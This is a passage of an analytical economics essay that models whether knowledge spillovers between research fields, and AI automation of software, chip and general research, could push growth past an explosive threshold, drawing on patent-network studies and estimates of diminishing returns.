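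Fields on a closed loop form the core of the set, and fields that receive links from the core but send none back form the periphery. In a simple model, activity in one field adds to activity in another at a constant rate. With a single link from lasers to data storage, activity in lasers stays constant and activity in data storage rises linearly. If data storage also has a link back to lasers, both grow exponentially. A loop of any length has this effect in the model because the model leaves out diminishing returns. Exponential growth is steady in percentage terms, and the percentage rate rises only if new links keep strengthening the core.

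The core expanded. In the early 1980s, the autocatalytic set consisted almost entirely of chemistry and metallurgy and accounted for about 10% of patents. By 2010, it included about half of all patent classes and almost 80% of patents. Most of those classes were in the core, which by then included all the electrical classes. At the start of the period, the average class outside the set had half as many patents as the average class inside it, and by 2011 it had a tenth as many.

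Napolitano and colleagues conclude that core fields appear in more patents because they receive knowledge from several other fields and benefit again when their own advances return. There are at least two other explanations. Patenting increased greatly over the period, and links are easier to detect in larger samples, so a field may join the core just because it has many patents. Shared locations could also create loops where no knowledge flows. A region that specialises in two fields usually does so for years, so each field will seem to precede the other and the method may find links in both directions. A better test would be whether a field's patenting speeds up after it joins the core.

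*Dynamic patterns of knowledge flows across technological domains* (2017) traced citations among 29 technologies over eight periods and found that knowledge flows increased mostly between technologies that were already linked. This would strengthen existing loops more than create new ones.

### Why better forecasts don't prove causation

Pichler and colleagues estimated how strongly the whole network amplifies growth. They fitted a model to patents from 1947 to 2002 and used it to forecast each field's patenting from 2003 to 2017. The average improvements of 28% and 20% reported earlier are percentage points of forecast error. If a forecast based only on a field's own history is wrong by 60%, adding the actual future growth of neighbouring fields would typically reduce the error to 32%, and using the network without that knowledge would reduce it to 40%. The second kind of network forecast,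 the only one available in practice, did better on average in 63% of fields but significantly worse in 18%.

In Pichler and colleagues' model, a field's new knowledge depends on its research effort and on the existing knowledge in the fields it cites, including its own. A network parameter gives the percentage rise in new knowledge when all that existing knowledge rises by 1%. The paper illustrates this with two technologies that draw equally on each other and a network parameter of 0.5. Research effort grows by 2% a year in the first technology and 5% in the second, and their knowledge grows by 2.75% and 4.25% respectively. If the growth of research effort in the first technology doubles to 4%, its knowledge growth rises to 4.25%. The second technology's knowledge growth also rises, to 4.75%, although its research effort still grows by 5% a year. Both growth rates then stay constant, because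 the gains passing back and forth between the technologies shrink with each round.

Growth would explode if the parameter were above 1, but the estimates from actual patents are 0.85 for growth over one year, 0.93 over five years and 0.94 over ten. If all fields advance together, the parameter equals 1 − β, so a value of 0.94 implies an aggregate β of 0.06. This suggests that spillovers between fields are almost strong enough to offset diminishing returns.

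But the estimates depend on the assumption that linked fields grow together because knowledge passes between them, not because they share a boom. Suppose no knowledge passes between fields, but changes in patent law make patenting grow by 30% in every field in one decade and by 10% in the next. The main equation has no term for changes that affect all fields at once, so it would fit these numbers perfectly with a network parameter of 1. Real patenting has had general booms, and they probably raise the estimate.

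The correlation disappeared when Pichler and colleagues reassigned the links at random, so a general boom can't explain all of it, but a boom confined to linked fields could. Liu and Ma deal with this problem more convincingly by using tax changes, but they show only that gains pass downstream. Nobody has used a comparable method to measure how much of a gain returns to the field where it began.

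### Steady growth despite stronger links

If spillovers had compounded strongly, growth should have accelerated as fields became more closely connected. Over the past two centuries, chemistry transformed dyes and medicines, physics gave rise to electrical engineering, and computing spread into almost every kind of research. Pichler and colleagues find that growth in linked fields has become more closely correlated over time. Yet output per person in the United States has grown at a remarkably steady rate since 1820, averaging 1.7% a year (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*).

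This is strong evidence that spillovers haven't been able to overcome diminishing returns by themselves. The number of researchers grew a great deal over the period, which should have made acceleration easier.

Spillovers could have been strong even though growth has been steady. In the two-technology example, growth is steady even though each technology depends heavily on the other. Without spillovers, the modern economy might have slowed down as easy ideas ran out. As long as research effort keeps growing, steady growth is consistent with a network parameter of zero or just below 1. The difference matters for forecasting because, if the parameter is just below 1, only a small push from AI would be needed to cross the threshold.

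### The long-run case for acceleration

Growth looks much less steady over thousands of years. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues noticed that the world's population had grown faster as it became larger. They fitted a curve to 24 historical estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years. The curve matched the actual population until the 1990s, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026). It then failed badly, implying that the population would be doubling every five years by 2016.

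Roodman applied a similar idea to gross world product, the total output of the world economy, since 10,000 BCE. Leaving out random shocks and a constant term, his equation is

growth rate = s · Y^B

where Y is world output and s is a constant. This has the same form as the earlier equation for a single field, with B in place of −β, so growth is explosive if B is above zero. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. Projected forward from 2019, the model reaches infinity in a median year of 2047. He doesn't expect this literally, since it conflicts with the laws of physics. He takes it as a sign that the economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that output could still increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI.

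*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) explains the same history as a series of jumps in the growth rate. Growth was roughly exponential within each of three eras, based on hunting, farming and industry, but it was much faster in each new era than in the one before. According to Roodman, a later version of this work projects that the economy would double within days in the next era. That projection extrapolates from very few transitions.

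Critics question whether the data can support either pattern. Estimates of output in the distant past are mostly guesswork. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) tested and rejected the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1). Garfinkel thinks growth before industrialisation may have followed no simple pattern. Rejecting B = 1 doesn't settle the question, because a lower value of B would still imply an explosion in Roodman's equation. But Roodman acknowledges that his model doesn't predict either the industrial revolution or the relatively slow, steady growth of recent decades. Korotayev finds a similar accelerating curve in the evolution of complexity over billions of years. He interprets the date at which the curve reaches infinity as a turning point, after which progress gradually slows.

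The cause of the acceleration matters more for the question of spillovers. The usual explanation is a loop through population: better technology produced more food, more food supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this loop and its later breakdown account for both the long acceleration and the steady growth since. As countries became rich, people started having fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra researchers. A model of this kind can explain the acceleration without dividing research into separate fields.

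Roodman's own results support the view that population was essential. When he fitted his equation to output per person, which is a better indicator of technology than total output, the fit was much worse, and the median simulated history reached infinity by 6600 BCE. The smooth acceleration in total output is therefore poor evidence that spillovers between fields compounded.

The population explanation has its own difficulty. Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in output per person barely changed. This is probably partly because the number of researchers grew faster than the population. The steady growth in output per person may also be temporary. In a non-technical article for the funder Open Philanthropy, Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment,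 the period in which Koschnick finds that theory and practice started to help each other.

AI could restore the old loop, in which extra food supported more people, if extra output paid for more computing power and so for more AI researchers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that forecasts of this kind are too sensitive to the returns to accumulated inputs. Growth eventually slows if those returns are even slightly below one, and output races to infinity if they are slightly above it. Roodman instead criticizes standard growth models, which he says produce steady growth only because economists assume that some input grows at a steady rate.

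## Calculating whether spillovers are strong enough to accelerate research

To tell whether weak or strong spillovers lie behind the steady growth of the past two centuries, a forecaster needs a model that includes both spillovers between fields and the growing difficulty of progress within each field. Davidson and colleagues provide a model in which research and automation in one field make research in other fields more productive, and they derive the condition under which growth becomes explosive. The calculation is easiest to follow before any automation, when people do all the research.

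### The growth equation and the feedback matrix

Let Sᵢ be the knowledge of field i, Lᵢ its research effort and gᵢ the growth rate of its knowledge. Without automation, we can write the core of a network model as one equation for each field:

gᵢ = δᵢ · Lᵢ^λ · Sᵢ^(−βᵢ) · [S₁^(kᵢ₁) · S₂^(kᵢ₂) · …]

The part before the square brackets is the earlier single-field equation, rewritten as a growth rate. The brackets contain the knowledge of every field except i. The exponent kᵢ₂ is the percentage rise in field i's research productivity when field 2's knowledge rises by 1%. The exponents in the brackets add up to field i's total spillover strength, k.

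Three forces act on the growth rate. If research effort in field i grows by nᵢ% a year, it pushes the growth rate up. The field's own accumulated knowledge pushes it down, because the easy ideas have gone, and new knowledge in other fields pushes it up again. Growth is steady when the forces balance:

βᵢgᵢ = λnᵢ + kᵢ₁g₁ + kᵢ₂g₂ + …

Dividing both sides by βᵢ gives the field's growth as the sum of λnᵢ/βᵢ, which comes from its own research effort, and a term (kᵢⱼ/βᵢ)gⱼ from each other field. The ratios kᵢⱼ/βᵢ make up the feedback matrix, which has a row for each receiving field, a column for each supplying field and zeros on the diagonal. An entry of 0.2 means that if the supplying field grows one percentage point faster, the receiving field eventually grows 0.2 percentage points faster.

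Multiplying the matrix by the growth that fields achieve through their own effort gives the first round of spillovers. Multiplying by the matrix again gives the second round, in which fields pass on the gains they just received, and so on. The loop strength, ρ, is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the average factor by which the gains grow or shrink from one round to the next. If spillovers from each field reach every other field, at least indirectly, there are three regimes.

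| Loop strength | If research effort stays constant | If research effort grows at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|
| ρ below 1 | Growth continues but slows down | Growth is steady |
| ρ equal to 1 | Growth is steady | Growth keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity |
| ρ above 1 | Growth is explosive | Growth is explosive, and sooner |

These regimes assume that a discovery helps other fields immediately. Adding a fixed delay keeps the threshold at one, but Ord shows that it prevents the model from reaching infinity in finite time.

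Davidson and colleagues add a second, economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive in their model if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns. If all fields are alike and a 1% rise in knowledge leads society to increase research effort by e%, the condition for explosive growth changes from k > β to k + λe > β. When research needs people, the number of people available to hire limits e, so overcoming diminishing returns depends mostly on the loop between fields.

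### From two fields to many

With two fields, the feedback matrix has only two entries that aren't zero, and the loop strength is

ρ = √(k₁₂ · k₂₁ / (β₁ · β₂))

Growth is explosive if k₁₂ · k₂₁ is greater than β₁ · β₂. The fraction under the square root is the share of a gain that returns to its source after one pass through the loop.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose chips have a β of 0.2 and materials a β of 2. A 1% rise in materials knowledge makes chip research 0.2% more productive, and a 1% rise in chip knowledge makes materials research 0.5% more productive. Suppose also that better microscopes would, before any feedback, raise materials knowledge by 1% in the long run. Chip research becomes 0.2% more productive, which eventually raises chip knowledge by 1% because diminishing returns in chips are so weak. Materials research then becomes 0.5% more productive, which raises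 materials knowledge by another 0.25%. This first round of feedback adds a quarter of the original gain, and ρ is the square root of that fraction, 0.5. All the rounds together increase the gain from 1% to 1.33%.

To reach the threshold, the product of the two spillovers would have to quadruple, which could happen if both doubled or if one became four times stronger. If either spillover is missing, ρ is zero however strong the other is.

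The formula becomes simpler still if there are many fields with the same β, the same total spillover strength k and the same growth in research effort. Every row of the feedback matrix then adds up to k/β, and this is also its largest eigenvalue:

ρ = k/β

Setting all the growth rates equal in the balance equation gives

g = λn/(β − k) = (λn/β) · 1/(1 − ρ)

Without spillovers, fields would grow at a rate of λn/β, and spillovers multiply that rate by 1/(1 − ρ). Spillovers therefore account for a share ρ of all growth. If ρ is 0.9, growth is ten times what it would be without spillovers, and nine-tenths of it comes from other fields' ideas.

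In the long run, ρ also equals the fraction defined in the first section, the share of automation's added progress that comes from spillovers. If automation makes research effort grow faster in every field, each extra percentage point of effort growth adds λ/β percentage points to a field's growth without spillovers from other fields, and λ/β times 1/(1 − ρ) with them. Over ten years the fraction is smaller, because other fields have to advance before they have extra discoveries to pass on.

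### Why citation shares cannot supply the loop strength

The patent data described earlier contain a matrix of links between fields, but its largest eigenvalue cannot be used as ρ. Analysts usually divide each field's citations by its total, as Liu and Ma do, so that every row of the matrix adds up to one. Any matrix of this kind has a largest eigenvalue of exactly one, however strong the spillovers are.

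In the three-field example, chip patents make 70% of their citations to chips, 24% to software and 6% to medical devices. If the ideas behind all these citations became ten times less useful, the shares would not change. Leaving out own-field citations doesn't fix this if the analyst then rescales the rows to add up to one.

Liu and Ma build their growth model directly on these shares. Leaving out the symbol for individual fields, their equation is

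growth of q = θ · ln(n/q)

Here q is a field's stock of knowledge, n is its flow of new innovation, and θ (λ in the paper) sets how quickly innovation adds to the stock. The flow n equals the number of scientists, times a constant, times an average of the knowledge in all fields, including the field itself, weighted by citation shares. If knowledge rises by 1% in every field, n and q both rise by 1%, so their ratio and growth stay the same. The gain from having more to build on exactly offsets the difficulty of finding something new.

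In the network equation, chips in the example would have a β of 0.3, because the 70% of knowledge that they draw from their own field offsets 0.7 of the fishing out, and a k of 0.3, from the other 30%. For medical devices, both numbers would be 0.4. The assumption of constant returns makes k equal to β in every field, and ρ equal to one, regardless of the patent data. Liu and Ma acknowledge this, writing that constant returns imply "sustained and nonexplosive growth". Results from their baseline model therefore can't count as evidence against an explosion, or as evidence that the economy is close to the threshold for one.

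The assumption suits Liu and Ma's own question of how to divide a given number of scientists among fields. The best division doesn't depend on how many scientists there are. They also work out an extension with diminishing returns, in which the recommended division has a similar form but gives less weight to benefits that reach consumers only after many steps.

Citation shares still help in calculating ρ, because they show how to divide a field's total k among the fields that supply it. This division matters when diminishing returns differ between fields. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that k is 0.35 in each of the three fields, divided according to their citations to the other two. If β is 0.5 for chips, 1 for software and 3 for medical devices, ρ is 0.44, whereas dividing k by the average β would give 0.23. Chips and software alone have a ρ of 0.42, so medical devices contribute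 almost nothing. A few closely linked fields with weak diminishing returns can therefore bring a network much nearer to the threshold than a calculation from averages would show.

### Estimating diminishing returns

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known estimates of β, about 3.1 for the American economy and 0.2 for computer chips. The method needs only a technology's growth rate and the number of researchers over time. Dividing the first by the second gives research productivity. If research productivity falls by 5% a year while the technology improves by 1.5% a year, each 1% of progress has made research about 3.3% less productive, so β is about 3.3.

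For the whole economy, the four economists measure progress by total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital don't explain. They measure research effort by dividing research spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. In the earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found that research effort had increased 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. At the average rate of decline, the economy has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

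These figures are also evidence against constant returns. Liu and Ma choose their parameters so that doubling research resources permanently adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual consumption growth. At that rate, a 23-fold increase should have added about three points, but productivity growth fell by a little under half.

The earlier version reports estimates for several areas. Its figure for the whole economy is slightly higher than the published one.

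| Area | Measure of progress | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | Total factor productivity | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | Crop yield | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | Crop yield | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Listed firms, over three decades | Sales, employment, market value or sales per worker | −4.5% to −14.5% | 0.9 to 1.8 |

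Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, yet β is much lower for chips because they improved so quickly. The number of transistors on a chip grew by 35% a year, and 6.8 divided by 35 is about 0.2. Firms multiplied their research effort 18-fold because better chips were worth so much in so many uses.

The estimate for chips depends on which research it includes. Counting only semiconductor research, measured by the semiconductor share of each firm's patents, gives a 4.8% annual fall in research productivity and a β of about 0.14. Counting only Intel's research gives a 13.6% annual fall and a β of about 0.39. In both cases, diminishing returns are far weaker than in the economy as a whole.

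Part of this contrast comes from the units. If a 35% increase in transistors makes a computer only 3.5% more useful, then β per unit of usefulness is 2 instead of 0.2. Loop strength doesn't depend on the choice of units, as long as the analyst measures β and the spillovers in the same ones. Measuring chips by usefulness instead of transistors would make β for chips ten times larger, but a 1% improvement in chips would also help other fields ten times as much, so the changes cancel out. They wouldn't cancel if β came from transistor counts and k from patents, and the resulting ρ would be meaningless.

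In their estimates, Bloom and colleagues assume that twice as many researchers achieve twice as much (λ = 1). With a λ of 0.75, the published β for the economy falls from 3.1 to about 2.3, but the returns to research, r, stay at about 0.32 because λ and β fall by the same proportion. The count of researchers also leaves out the foreign research that American firms benefit from. If that research has grown faster than American research, diminishing returns are stronger than estimated.

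Some of the measured decline in research productivity may not come from ideas getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may have moved towards "defensive" research, which protects their market position. Ideas may also be as easy to find as ever but add less to output, perhaps because fewer firms adopt them. In that case β for knowledge itself would be lower than β for productivity, and spillovers between fields would be closer to the threshold than the aggregate figure suggests.

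None of this casts much doubt on the finding that research productivity fell. The estimated number of researchers would have to be wrong by a factor of more than ten to eliminate the decline for the whole economy, and research productivity fell in over 85% of sampled firms.

### A worked calculation

When all fields advance together, the balance equation contains only the difference between β and k. As in the earlier example of software and chips, an analyst who treats them as a single field will therefore estimate

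aggregate β = own-field β − k

If the aggregate estimate of β is positive, k must be smaller than own-field β, and ρ must be below one. Direct spillovers between fields were already helping researchers in every year of the data, and research still got harder. For fields that are roughly alike, an aggregate β of 3.1 therefore implies that direct spillovers alone haven't been explosive, whatever their size.

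The argument is weaker when fields differ. A group of fields could have a ρ above one among themselves and still be too small to affect the national total for some time, though fields that grow explosively would eventually dominate it.

Calculating ρ requires a value for k, which nobody has measured directly. The closest substitutes come from the patent regressions, in which a 1% increase in expected patenting from upstream fields was associated with about 0.35% more patents in narrow classes and 0.85% more in broad subcategories. Using these figures for k, with an aggregate β of 3.1, gives the following results.

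| | k = 0.35 | k = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Own-field β (3.1 + k) | 3.45 | 3.95 |
| Loop strength ρ (k divided by own-field β) | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Growth multiplier, 1/(1 − ρ) | 1.11 | 1.27 |
| Increase in k needed to reach ρ = 1 | 9.9-fold | 4.6-fold |

On these numbers, spillovers supply between a tenth and about a fifth of growth, and the economy is a long way from the threshold.

We can also use them to fill in the three versions of the next ten years described in the first section. Suppose research effort in every field suddenly becomes ten times what it would have been, the old pace of progress is 1.5% a year, and λ is one. In the connected version, progress starts at ten times the old pace, but diminishing returns slow it to 2.3 times the old pace by the end of the decade. The decade produces about 42 years' worth of progress, 32 more than without the jump. If each field received only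 the ideas it would have received anyway, the gain would be 30 years with a k of 0.35, or 27 years with a k of 0.85. Spillovers therefore account for about 6% or 14% of the added progress, compared with 10% or 22% in the long run.

The total of 42 years is the same for both values of k, because it depends only on aggregate β. A forecaster who expects all fields to speed up together can predict the total without knowing how strong the spillovers between them are. The strength of the spillovers matters when some fields speed up and others don't, or when AI changes it.

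Patent elasticities are only a proxy for k, and they could overestimate or underestimate it. A productive upstream field may attract more researchers to the fields that cite it. The extra patents would then reflect more effort rather than higher productivity, and the estimate of k would be too high. But patents miss most of the help that comes from science and shared tools, which would make the estimate too low.

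The units don't match either, since these values of k refer to patents and β refers to productivity. If the stock of patented knowledge grows three times as fast as productivity, converting k to productivity units triples its two values to 1.05 and 2.55, and ρ rises to 0.25 and 0.45. To reach the threshold, spillovers would then have to become about four times as strong with the lower value of k, or about twice as strong with the higher one.

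The result is even more sensitive to aggregate β.

| Aggregate β | ρ if k = 0.35 | ρ if k = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (whole economy) | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 (near the estimates for listed firms) | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 (the estimate for chips) | 0.64 | 0.81 |

The bottom row mixes transistors with patents, so it shows only the direction of the effect. In a group of technologies that improve as easily as chips have, modest spillovers could bring ρ close to one.

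Pichler and colleagues' network parameter of 0.94 implied an aggregate β of 0.06, far below 3.1. Part of the gap comes from a difference in units. If patented knowledge grows three times as fast as productivity, a β of 3.1 for productivity corresponds to about 1.0 for patents. Most of the remaining gap may come from the general booms in patenting discussed earlier. The estimate of 3.1 seems a better guide for the economy as a whole because it comes from measured research effort and productivity, but it is less reliable for any particular group of fields.

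### Counting spillovers twice

Most estimates of the returns to research, r, divide the growth of a technology by the growth of research effort in its field, which credits all of the growth to the field's own researchers. In a network of fields that are alike, this ratio equals λ/(β − k), which overstates the correct value, λ/β, by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ).

Computer chips show how large the error could be. Transistor counts grew by 35% a year while research effort grew by 6.8%, so r appears to be about 5. Suppose that new ideas from chemistry, optics and software made chip research 3.5% more productive each year (an invented figure). Without this help, research productivity would have fallen by 10.3% a year instead of 6.8%. Own-field β is then 10.3 divided by 35, or 0.29, and r is 3.4. The usual method would therefore overstate r for chip research on its own by about half.

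Bloom and colleagues discuss this case, using the example of a discovery in materials science that improves chips. They point out that spillovers raise measured research productivity, so spillovers can't explain why it has fallen. This is correct and strengthens their main conclusion, but it also means that their β for chips is too low to use as the own-field β in a network model.

Adding spillovers to the r of 5 would therefore count them twice, as in the earlier example of software and chips. To avoid this, a forecaster can either use own-field β and include every spillover, or use aggregate β and include only the amount by which spillovers exceed their historical strength.

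The economic loop can cause a similar error. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by wages, but laboratories also buy equipment, which usually becomes cheaper relative to wages as technology improves. The money that would hire one researcher therefore buys more equipment each decade, and this gain from a richer economy makes measured research productivity fall more slowly. If equipment makes up 30% of research spending, and wages rise in line with technology while equipment prices don't, the measured β is too low by 0.3. A forecaster should therefore raise the published estimate from 3.1 to 3.4 before adding the full economic loop.

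Forecasters can catch most mistakes of this kind by running a model on the actual growth of research effort since the 1930s before using it to predict the future. If the model shows productivity accelerating through the twentieth century, it has probably counted some of the spillovers twice.

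## Adding AI as a research tool that many fields share

Patent evidence suggests that direct spillovers would have to become several times stronger to make growth explosive. But AI could also link fields that have no use for each other's ideas, by serving as a tool they share. Davidson and colleagues include these links in their network model and calculate how much work AI would have to do for growth to become explosive.

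### How automation creates links between fields

In the model, AI systems add to research in the same way as extra researchers. The amount of AI labour is computing power multiplied by the quality of the software, and computing power depends on how many chips there are and how good they are:

AI labour = number of chips × chip quality × software quality

The links between fields follow from this product. If programmers find a way to run the same AI system on half the computing power, the available AI labour doubles in chip research, drug research and software research itself. Better chips also increase AI labour in all these fields, as does higher economic output, because it pays for more chips.

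Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They divide the tokens (words or pieces of words) OpenAI can generate in a day, about 10 trillion, by the average number models used in tests of AI research lasting up to eight hours, about 500,000. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's.

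How much a field gains from extra AI labour depends on its automation share, f, and its returns to research, r. If AI performs 5% of the tasks in chip research, 1% more AI labour raises total research input by 0.05%. Multiplying that by r gives the long-run improvement in chips. Davidson and colleagues use an r of about 1 for AI software and 5 for chips. For general research, which raises productivity in the rest of the economy, the corresponding figure is 0.53. That figure is consistent with Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32 if labour earns about 60% of income, because higher productivity also leads to more investment in buildings and machinery, which raises output further.

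Suppose AI performs all the tasks in software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else, and the amount of AI labour rises by 1%. In the long run, the gain comes back in four ways:

1. Software research has 1% more input, so software improves by 1%.
2. Chip research has 0.05% more input, so chips improve by 0.25%.
3. The production of goods and services rises by 0.05%, which pays for 0.05% more chips.
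4. General research has 0.05% more input, which raises output, and so the number of chips, by a further 0.03%.

Together these add about 1.33% to AI labour. This is more than the original 1%, so the next round is larger still, and growth is explosive. The general condition for this is

f_Y + 1·f_S + 5·f_H + 0.53·f_A > 1

where the four automation shares are for production (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and general research (A). The sum plays the same role as the loop strength in the previous section, but it also includes the feedback from a field to itself.

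All of this feedback between fields comes through the supply of AI labour. Davidson and colleagues set direct spillovers to zero in their baseline, so a discovery in chemistry doesn't help a chip designer find new ideas. The result therefore doesn't depend on the uncertain patent estimates of spillover strength.

The r of 5 for chips includes past direct spillovers from other fields. It is reasonable if AI speeds up those fields along with chips, but too high if AI speeds up chip research alone.

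### How much automation would be enough

| Where AI performs the tasks | Share of tasks needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Production and all research | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | About 100% |

Most of these thresholds are low because chips have improved so much for each increase in research effort. The problem of outside help affects the figure for hardware alone the most. In the earlier example, which used an invented amount of help from other fields, the r for chip research alone was 3.4. With that r, AI would have to perform 29% of hardware research instead of 20%.

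It is hard to say how close the world is to these thresholds, because companies don't report automation shares in the form the model uses. Anthropic's figure for August is 26%, but Chan and colleagues also report that AI had written over 80% of the company's approved code in May. If 26% is the right share for software research, AI would have to perform about 15% of hardware research to reach the threshold without any automation elsewhere. If 80% is right, 4% would be enough. Neither figure measures AI's share of all the tasks involved in improving AI software across the industry.

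Crossing the threshold also doesn't mean growth will accelerate soon. If the sum is 1.01, each round of feedback is barely larger than the last, and the acceleration may take a long time to become noticeable. Davidson and colleagues therefore simulate the path of growth. With full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere, their model reaches infinity within six years. This isn't a literal forecast, and Chan and colleagues point out that hardware improvements usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

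### How much of the feedback crosses between fields

In the six-year simulation, software accounts for about 75% of the sum, chips 19%, production 4% and general research 2%. If AI performs the same share of tasks everywhere, chips account for about 66%, software and production 13% each, and general research 7%.

These percentages show which improvements add to the supply of AI labour. Whether progress comes mainly from across fields also depends on which field uses that labour. In the first case, software research gets about 75% of its additional AI labour from better software. Chip research gets only 19% from better chips, and drug research gets almost all of its additional AI labour from improvements outside its own field. The feedback that speeds up research is therefore mainly within the field for AI software and mainly across fields for most other research.

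This applies only to gains from better or more plentiful AI, not to the speed-up within a field when its researchers first hand over work to existing systems.

If full automation of software research improved only software, and the supply of chips stayed constant, the sum would be exactly 1, and software would grow at a steady exponential rate. The links to chips and output add 0.33, a quarter of the total feedback, and make growth explosive.

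That result depends on the r for software. With 5% automation elsewhere, spillovers determine whether growth is explosive only when this r is between about 0.67 and 1.

When every field has the same automation share, a share between 13% and 20% makes growth explosive only because the fields are linked. Above 20%, the loop from better chips to more chip research is enough by itself to make growth explosive.

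### Testing the estimates of returns to research

The value of 1 for software draws on evidence from computer chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* presents chess as an exception in a field where researchers seldom have frequent measurements of progress. Developers of chess programs can test a change by having two versions play each other many times, which produces good data. But chess is unusual because its rules never change and a test game takes little compute. Some ideas for a leading AI model can be tested properly only with a large and expensive training run.

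Later estimates are mostly higher. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) compares progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models with the growth in the number of papers on each subject. Chan and colleagues take their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from this comparison. Only the estimate for language models has a 90% range entirely above one (1.07 to 3.2). The data for the other two subjects are consistent with research either speeding up or slowing down after full automation.

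The newest estimate is again close to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the returns for software efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. Efficiency here means how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power, on tasks it can already perform.

The returns also determine how quickly progress would accelerate. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, using averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about 17 months if the first takes 4.5 months. But most growth models rule out a λ above 1. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, a tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

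#### Experiments need computing power

Much of the past progress in AI software may have come from growth in computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that from 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of AI software threefold. They give computing about two-thirds of the weight in research input, which implies an r of about 0.96 when both inputs grow. If automation increases labour while computing power for experiments stays constant, they argue, estimates of r should be cut to a third, which would reduce even an estimate of 1.9 to about 0.6.

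It isn't clear that the cut should be this large. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested whether more research labour can make up for less computing power, and two versions of their analysis suggested opposite answers. According to Chan and colleagues, the pessimistic answer, that it can't, applies if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and AI might help them do this better.

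A shortage of computing power for experiments would also make spillovers more important. Suppose experiments make up two-thirds of the input to software research and AI labour makes up the other third. A 1% improvement in software then raises the input by 0.33%, while 1% more computing power raises it by 1% because it increases both AI labour and experiments. If the r for software is 1, two-thirds of the growth in software's research input comes from outside the field, compared with a quarter in the original example.

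Explosive growth is harder to reach in this case. Even if software research is fully automated, 5% automation elsewhere is no longer enough, though about 6% would be. Software would accelerate only if chips and the wider economy accelerated too. A forecaster who thinks experiments are the main constraint should therefore expect a slower acceleration, but attribute more of it to spillovers.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured progress in software may come from better training data and from a few changes that help a lot only when developers use a lot of computing power. Chan and colleagues give the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example of such a change. This is another reason estimates of software progress may include gains that came partly from chips.

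#### Research by people and research by AI

All of these estimates describe research done mainly by people. AI researchers could have higher returns if they share results faster and coordinate better, or lower returns if copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas and so duplicate more work than the same number of people would.

Chan and colleagues' calculation also assumes that doubling software quality is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. But a better system may solve problems that no number of weaker systems could, which would make the true returns higher. Most estimates use progress in training efficiency, which reduces the cost of creating a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on the cost of running a finished model, and the returns to reducing that cost may differ.

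Counting researchers is difficult too, because ideas move between fields. Ho and Whitfill mention residual connections, which language models use but which owe much to work on computer vision. Counts based on language-model papers leave out this outside effort. If it grew more slowly than the effort inside the field, total research input grew more slowly than measured, and the returns to all the relevant research are higher than estimated. As with chips, the returns to language-model research alone could still be lower.

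The r of 5 for chips refers to research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people, but AI labour replaces only the people. If labour accounts for half of research input, extra AI labour without extra equipment has an effective r of 2.5.

The next table shows how the results change with these assumptions.

| r for software | r for chips | Threshold with equal automation everywhere | Threshold for software and hardware research | Sum with full software automation and 5% elsewhere |
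|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 13% | 17% | 1.33 |
| 1.9 | 5 | 12% | 14% | 2.23 |
| 0.45 | 5 | 14% | 18% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 20% | 29% | 1.20 |

The returns for software hardly affect the threshold for broad automation, but they determine whether automating software research is enough to set off an explosion. The returns for chips matter more if automation is broad. The software estimate is therefore the most important one for a forecaster who expects AI companies to automate their own work long before anyone else's.

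### Can the remaining human tasks hold everything back?

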